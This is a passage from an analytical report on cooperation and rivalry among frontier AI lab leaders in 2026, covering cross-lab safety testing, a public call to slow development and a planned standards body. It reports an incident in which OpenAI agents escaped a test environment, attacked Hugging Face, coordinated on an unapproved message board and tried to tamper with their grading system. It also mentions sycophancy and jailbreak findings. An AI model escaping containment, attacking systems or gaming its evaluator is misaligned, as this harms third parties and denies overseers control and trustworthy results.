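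As of early December, no public account had placed those four men in the same room. The nearest event was a White House lunch on September 29, where technology executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Amodei and Musk signed for their companies. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed for Alphabet, and Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) also names Brockman as the signer, but NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* lists Altman among the guests, so it isn't certain whether Altman attended.

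What the executives said in private that same day differed from what they showed the public. Just after they agreed to sign, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. They then went outside and presented a united industry to reporters. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from *The Wall Street Journal*, which attributed it to unnamed people.

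### Summits and signed statements

Leaders who appear on stage together can make conditional offers publicly, as Hassabis and Amodei did when they discussed a pause at the World Economic Forum. But a summit audience can't turn such an offer into the terms of an agreement.

The best-known summit moment of 2026 came on February 19, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked 13 technology leaders at the India AI Impact Summit to join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, avoided each other's hands for several seconds and then raised their fists, according to *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026). Altman said afterward that he had been confused. Amodei blamed disorganization, saying the organizers had changed the order of the line at the last minute. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why the others on stage managed to join hands.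 The gesture fits other evidence of bad feeling between the two men, but it is weak evidence about safety policy.

A signed statement records agreement more clearly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and other public figures. Musk and Zuckerberg did not. The organizers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign, but this also meant that signers didn't have to change anything they did. Its main effect was to put the leaders of three competing labs on record as believing that the technology they were building might cause human extinction, which has made it harder for any of them to dismiss the risk later.

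Signers of the 2026 White House accord promised more: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. It also says that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. According to Politico, as relayed by Stan, Zuckerberg drafted the accord. The rivals who signed it committed to act separately, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether any of them would wait for the others.

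### Public posts aimed at rivals

Leaders also negotiate in public, through essays and posts on X. In July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Because the plans were public, each leader could see, without calling the other two, how far they were willing to go. On September 12, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours of his essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) contrasts that speed with years of feuding.

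A lab leader's public post can commit their company, and outsiders can quote it if the company later does something else. But customers, investors, employees and politicians also read it, so it is hard to tell whether a post is a message to a rival or marketing. In October Altman wrote on X that he was uncomfortable with people giving "religious force" to AI models or surrendering human judgment to them, and called this "a real safety issue." NDTV treated the post as a jab at Anthropic, which had been consulting religious scholars about Claude's moral education. Altman may have meant it as a jab, but he also stated a real disagreement about how people should treat a model's judgment.

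### Researchers who tested a rival's models

The most detailed public example of safety cooperation between rivals is a technical exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models in June and July 2025. Both published their results in August. They relaxed some of the models' outer safeguards so that the researchers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

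Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in long simulated conversations and tasks designed to bring out bad behavior. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear.

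OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. On questions that tested whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

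Anthropic published a result that favored a competitor, which makes its report more believable. Still, the comparison was rough because each lab knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them, and the scenarios were artificial. All the models were already on the market, so a bad result could not have delayed their release. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched that August, had improved in several of the areas tested, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's findings caused the improvement.

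Musk's 2026 proposal would go further by giving competitors "a week or two" to review a new model. He argued that they have the technical knowledge and "an incentive to keep the others honest," as Huamani quotes him. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate faults, because delaying a rival's launch could win them customers. They would also learn how strong the rival's next model was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge can increase the danger when the race is close. An independent evaluator would not have the same incentive to exaggerate faults, and could keep the results from competitors.

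### People who change employers

Researchers who move between labs bring knowledge of how their old employer really works. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He joined Anthropic the same month. Confidentiality agreements restrict what such researchers can pass on, but the researchers keep their opinions about which precautions were useful. Such moves can spread good practice but also distrust, since the people who leave are often the unhappiest.

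Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI, and he aimed his warning at both companies. His experience at both made him harder to dismiss as loyal to one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that many researchers at both companies do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the risk within a decade at more than 10 percent. Rivals and the public learned something about opinion inside the labs from his reply, without a chief executive having to approve it.

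Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that after the fifth time the other company "gets really sick of it," according to the headline of an article listed on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. When the reason is safety, the rival learns that it is losing staff because of weak precautions. But pay also affects where people choose to work. Fortune (2026) reported that a filing from Musk's case alleged that Meta had offered leading researchers $100 million or more and tried to poach OpenAI's employees.

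### The feuds

The most bitter dispute, between Musk and Altman, went to trial in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission.

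Rival lab leaders evidently can contact one another quickly when they want something. Musk, who calls his former partner "Scam Altman," discussed a settlement with Brockman two days before jury selection. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America," according to Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk threatens to make Sam Altman to most hated man*. OpenAI's lawyers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, called this proof that he was attacking a competitor. Court filings also revealed that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing a takeover of OpenAI, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up.

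The hostility between Altman and Amodei has shown in advertising and interviews. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, each opening with a word such as "betrayal" or "deception." *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman calling the commercials "clearly dishonest" and saying that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people." Fortune reported that Amodei apologized in March for a leaked memo that had called OpenAI staff "gullible." In April, after an attack on his home, Altman said on a podcast that the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI "doesn't help" (Mint, *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*).

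VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarizes a new book by the journalist Kevin Roose, in which Amodei comes across as believing he must build a dangerous technology before reckless people do. VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. This reading of Amodei's motives is second-hand, but if it is accurate, enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI is high in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because Amodei would see an OpenAI victory as a danger in itself.

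### Whether distrust has blocked cooperation

Amodei says distrust ended cooperation once. In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that disagreements over safety would not have been enough to make him leave OpenAI. He said he left because he felt he couldn't trust people there, and described "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty." This is much harsher than his earlier explanation. He was speaking more than five years after the split, as the head of OpenAI's chief rival, so he had reason to make the story harsher.

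After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Amodei declined both offers. Altman was out at that point, so distrust of him can't fully explain why the two companies stayed apart.

Since the split, OpenAI and Anthropic have often been hostile to each other while cooperating on safety. Shortly before they published their test results in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The two companies fought over advertising in February 2026, and by September they were holding private talks about safety.

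Friendship between leaders doesn't seem essential to cooperation on safety. Amodei says that he has known Hassabis for 15 years and trusts him, and that the two "swap safety ideas all the time." But the detailed cross-testing that has been published was between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may share more in private. Their good relations also have a commercial side, because Anthropic buys computing power from Google.

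Some resistance to cooperation comes mostly from disagreements about power and risk rather than personal dislike. Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk opposed a self-regulatory body backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, arguing that it could give dominant companies too much influence, according to Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang also see less danger in AI than Amodei does, so they would have reason to reject a slowdown even if they liked him.

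Distrust probably has its greatest effect on which kinds of cooperation leaders will accept. A private promise to delay a training run means little to someone who thinks the speaker is dishonest, but a test result is useful even if the two chief executives despise each other. Amodei told Bloomberg that "trustworthy actors" should adopt common standards first and leave the others little choice but to follow. This plan wouldn't require him to trust Altman, but it would require a majority of the industry, and companies left out of the first group might fight it.

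No public document shows a lab rejecting a specific safety arrangement because its leader distrusted a rival. Such a refusal would most likely have happened in a call or private message, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that it never happened.

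## The public agreement of September 2026 to slow down

Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all called for slower AI development on September 12, 2026. The idea had been gaining support inside the labs for about two months. Their posts made news because the four men rarely agree. But none of them specified a pace, and Musk soon described a slowdown quite different from the one Amodei had asked for.

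### From the July incident to the September essay

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had first escaped from an isolated test environment. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and agents also tried to tamper with the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

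According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems, and told the public two days later. If the lab running the test needed a week to notice, a competitor would have had little chance of detecting it from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

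Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask any lab to slow down.

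The statement had management's support at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic publicly supported the statement and pointed out that Amodei had signed it. The signatures therefore show that many employees shared the worry, but they are weaker evidence that staff pushed reluctant executives into supporting the statement.

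By early September, senior people at OpenAI were going further. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." (Alignment means getting a model to act on the goals and values its developers intend.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the post on September 6 as a sign of growing agreement among industry leaders.

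Two days later Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." His posts drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and prominent lawmakers took notice. On September 10, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publicly raised concerns about the pace of development.

Altman raised a possible joint slowdown with OpenAI's staff at a company-wide meeting that same week, according to the Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Bloomberg paraphrased him from unnamed sources, so his exact words aren't public, but the account describes slowing development, not stopping it completely. OpenAI declined to comment. It also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal,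 according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. OpenAI would have had less reason to ask that if it only wanted good publicity. It was therefore already considering something similar when Amodei published his essay.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months they could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every lab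 should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei never explains how he arrived at the 6-to-12-month forecast, and that the agents were working on a test range with their safeguards switched off. The first criticism is fair. The second matters less, because labs have to run such tests to learn what a model can do, and the problem was that the agents escaped from one.

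Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others first proposed one. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

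This explains why time is worth more now than it was in 2023, but not why labs should slow down this year rather than next year, when the models will be even more informative. To justify slowing down now, Amodei relies on his claim about recursive self-improvement. If AI is starting to accelerate its own development, labs that wait may have little time left. The evidence for that acceleration comes largely from the labs themselves.

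His plan has three steps, which he says labs and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
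3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

In Holland & Knight's account of how the second step might work, a model that passed a set threshold, such as a certain success rate at exploiting software flaws, would have to meet agreed alignment standards before its developer could continue training or release it. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. According to a footnote, some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make agreements that the law might otherwise forbid.

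For the third step, he described four levels of international agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists them from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement; and a broad slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

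### What each leader endorsed

According to Berkowitz, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12, and Musk replied an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

| Leader | On slowing down | On embedded evaluators | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Labs must slow the rate at which capabilities improve | Anthropic commits now | Democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows |
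| Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI "will do the same" | Progress will still be rapid |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | No commitment reported that day | Research itself is unlikely to slow |
| Hassabis | "The direction is correct" | No commitment reported that day | "The details need working through" |

Altman's reply was the most specific. He adopted the first step for OpenAI and said pacing had been a primary topic there for weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He also wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safeguards such as monitoring have significant costs. He seemed less worried about the law than Amodei, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything a lab does alone, but OpenAI had asked Congress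 about a joint limit on speed.

Hassabis linked the essay to the industry standards body he had proposed in July. He endorsed a general direction, which left him free to reject any specific limit.

Musk's support was the biggest surprise, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. By contrast, Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of models, including those that only a lab's own staff can use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale, so withholding it from customers would not have prevented the attack.

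Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Miller (2026) wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the three leaders had endorsed "variations" of the plan. The leaders' statements left at least five questions open.

- Speed. Nobody said how much slower progress should be. Outsiders can't test Altman's phrase, because they can't observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.
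- Date. Nobody said when the slowdown would begin or what would end it.
- Measure. Labs could count computing power, but Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data center training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes.
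- Check. Embedded evaluators could verify a promise, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit them.
- Penalty. A lab that sped up again would face embarrassment and nothing else.

### The leaders who declined

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, citing the "significant liability" that AI companies already face if their models cause harm, according to Huamani. Huang said market forces were enough and the industry needed no new laws. His company, Nvidia, isn't a frontier lab, but it sells chips to most of the labs and would probably lose sales if they trained fewer or smaller models.

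The July incident is a good test of their argument. The agents attacked another company, not OpenAI's customers, and The New Indian Express notes that customers' choices don't put a price on that kind of harm. Courts can make a lab pay for it, but only afterward, and no lab could pay for a catastrophe. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei also rejected the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. He wants liability to remain in force alongside new regulation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

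Microsoft's two AI leaders took positions in between. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but said a handful of organizations must not control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely. But he criticized Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person, which he thinks increases the risks.

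Meta's refusal matters mainly because it could make a slowdown harder to sustain. Meta competes with the other labs for customers and could win some from any that held back.

### The objections

Many critics saw the essay as a sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that its technology might overwhelm the world is also evidence to investors that the technology is powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions," since he was not worried enough to delay the offering. OpenAI did delay its own offering. In an interview released on the day of the essay, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This could have been a sacrifice, but the company may have had other reasons to wait,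 and safety is a more flattering reason to give than most. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that the essay did the company little commercial harm, so publishing it does little to prove Amodei's sincerity, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

Lobbying is another test of sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. That doesn't answer the charge, because a company can adopt a precaution voluntarily and still oppose a law that would stop it from dropping the precaution later.

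Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned of a cartel and said the rules could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." Cohere would probably be outside that group, so he has an interest too, but others made the same argument. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a case of raising rivals' costs: Anthropic accepts a burden, then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only large companies could afford strict rules. It also notes that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

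Amodei answers that regulation should cover every US frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. Government, rather than a private group of companies, would then set the limits. The New Indian Express also notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which complicates the critics' case because a company rarely captures a government that is punishing it.

Whether pacing would protect the leading labs depends on the rule. A cap on the most advanced capabilities restricts whichever lab is ahead and gives the others time to catch up, which a dominant company would not normally want. Requiring every developer to pay for expensive certification would favor the richest. Amodei's essay allows for either rule, so Gomez's worry is reasonable, but it mostly concerns how the rules are written.

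Other critics thought the plan too weak to matter. Karpf mainly objects to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them do may end up applying for the engineers' jobs, and Karpf thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it audited. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the arrangement would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the labs publish firm commitments. But METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports Amodei. METR had no power to punish anyone, yet it showed that the attack was far larger than people had believed. Evaluators can therefore provide useful information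 even if they can't enforce anything, as long as the lab lets them in and lets them publish.

### China and the White House

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins." David Sacks, a former Trump official, had argued in August that a federal regulator would create long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China," according to Fortune (2026). On the night of Amodei's essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

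Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Altman's indirect reply to the president, a joke about winning the Nobel Peace Prize. More seriously, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Trump had also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. That theory also supports Sacks's suspicion.

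Amodei had already conceded part of the point about China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead." He wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but if the lead is closer to the four months by which Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones, a slowdown among democracies alone would allow only a fraction of that. He therefore also wants to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Slowing down and trying to pull further ahead are consistent aims, since a longer lead would permit a longer slowdown, though The New Indian Express sees a tension between them. Pursuing both does make an agreement with China harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI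 development and preserve American dominance.

The New Indian Express also cites a model of a two-player race in which the side that is behind stops racing at full speed when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence with China about incidents might do more for safety than export controls. Amodei spends one sentence on sharing evidence and three paragraphs on chips.

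### An agreement, a shared opinion or a signal

Chatbot subscribers who sued the labs on September 18 allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement. The public statements alone are not an agreement in the practical sense, because they don't specify what each side must do, which the others would need to know to recognize a breach. Musk or Hassabis could have started his largest training run on September 13 without breaking any commitment in what he wrote the day before.

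The leaders probably shared an opinion. They had all seen the same incident, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns before Amodei published. But that may not fully explain their public agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been talking privately about safety for weeks, so their leaders may have known roughly how the others would respond. SpaceXAI was not reported to be in those talks, so they don't explain Musk's reply as well.

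The posts were also signals to rivals, and some were more credible than others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit evaluators were specific enough for outsiders to check later. The New Indian Express says the three endorsements "cost nothing" because none named a rate, which is right about Musk and Hassabis but a little unfair to Altman, given OpenAI's promise. The leaders also had good reason to show Washington that they could restrain themselves, since members of Congress were demanding action, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause, and the midterm elections were 51 days away.

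The conditions for cooperation had improved. Each leader had more reason to believe that the others would consider holding back, and the July incident had made unrestrained racing look worse for everyone. But the other payoffs had barely changed. A lab that raced while its rivals held back would still take customers from them and pay no fine.

In the simple repeated game, these changes have opposite effects. With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing, restraint required a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the incident lowers the payoff from mutual racing to 0.5, that minimum falls to (5 − 3)/(5 − 0.5), or about 0.44. But if Meta or Chinese labs also take enough customers to cut the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2, it rises to about 0.67. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how companies outside an understanding could undo the effect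 of a frightening incident on those inside it.

The September statements are best read as a signal that several labs might slow down if others did. By early December, Amodei was asking for legislation to do what they could not. In his second essay, he called for a federal law with at least five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

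## The plan for a common safety standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been privately discussing an organization that might write a common safety standard and check whether labs met it. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The September statements had not settled who would do either job. All three companies already belonged to an industry safety group, but that group has no power over its members.

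### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

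The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help its members and others share information. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. If one lab discovers a prompt that gets around safety training, it can warn the others before criminals use it on their models. Rivals have good reason to cooperate on this, since a warning does the sender little harm and a scandal at one company can hurt them all. The Forum has also published guidance on testing and helped start a research fund of more than $10 million.

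But it can't order a member to delay a model or fine one that ignores its guidance. A lab also can't learn from warnings about flaws whether its rivals have cut their testing short, which it would need to know before agreeing to hold back.

### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

Hassabis published his plan for a stronger body on July 14, 2026. A month earlier, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The labs therefore had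 a commercial as well as a safety reason to want a standards body, because they can plan for a predictable review more easily than for a sudden ban.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a process that would become stricter over time.

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer lets people download it.
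2. Labs voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough.

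He based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates US brokers and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, monitors for market manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. In practice that means FINRA, so a firm it expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

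In its voluntary stage, Hassabis's body would lack the legal power that makes FINRA effective. A brokerage can't opt out of FINRA's rules and keep trading, but a lab could decline a review and release its model anyway. Only the third step would change that, and it would need a law or other government action. Amodei instead favored a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block models from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

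Hassabis's plan quickly won support from rivals. Microsoft's Nadella and Suleyman endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman signaled his approval. Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions." Hassabis had already spent months briefing other lab leaders, the Trump administration and European officials. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

### Musk's alternative

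Musk's own proposal that July needed no new institution. He suggested that rival labs review one another's models before release and that the leading companies hold "some sort of call once every few weeks" about safety and security, according to Webull's *Elon Musk's Pitch for AI Firms To Peer Review Each Other's Models*. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported that governments would step in only if a company failed to deal with a serious concern.

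The calls could have started within days. But a company could dismiss a rival's objection as self-interested, and no neutral party would decide who was right. The threat of government action might make companies listen, provided the government was willing to act on a competitor's complaint. Musk had spoken favorably of Hassabis's plan, but he later opposed the self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic backed.

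### From private talks to SAFA

At first the three labs hoped to set up the new body with the government. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. White House staff drafted an executive order.

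The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new regulation, according to The Information's unnamed sources, as relayed in Chinese by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay instead to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, since Zuckerberg and Huang had allies there.

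If the White House did make that request, the three labs cooperated partly in response to the government. Their cooperation would then be weaker evidence that rivals will coordinate on their own, and the project would be harder to call a private conspiracy. The report of the request relies on anonymous sources, but Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the talks. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to hold them, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

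On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the plan gives it four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
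- spelling out what labs must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

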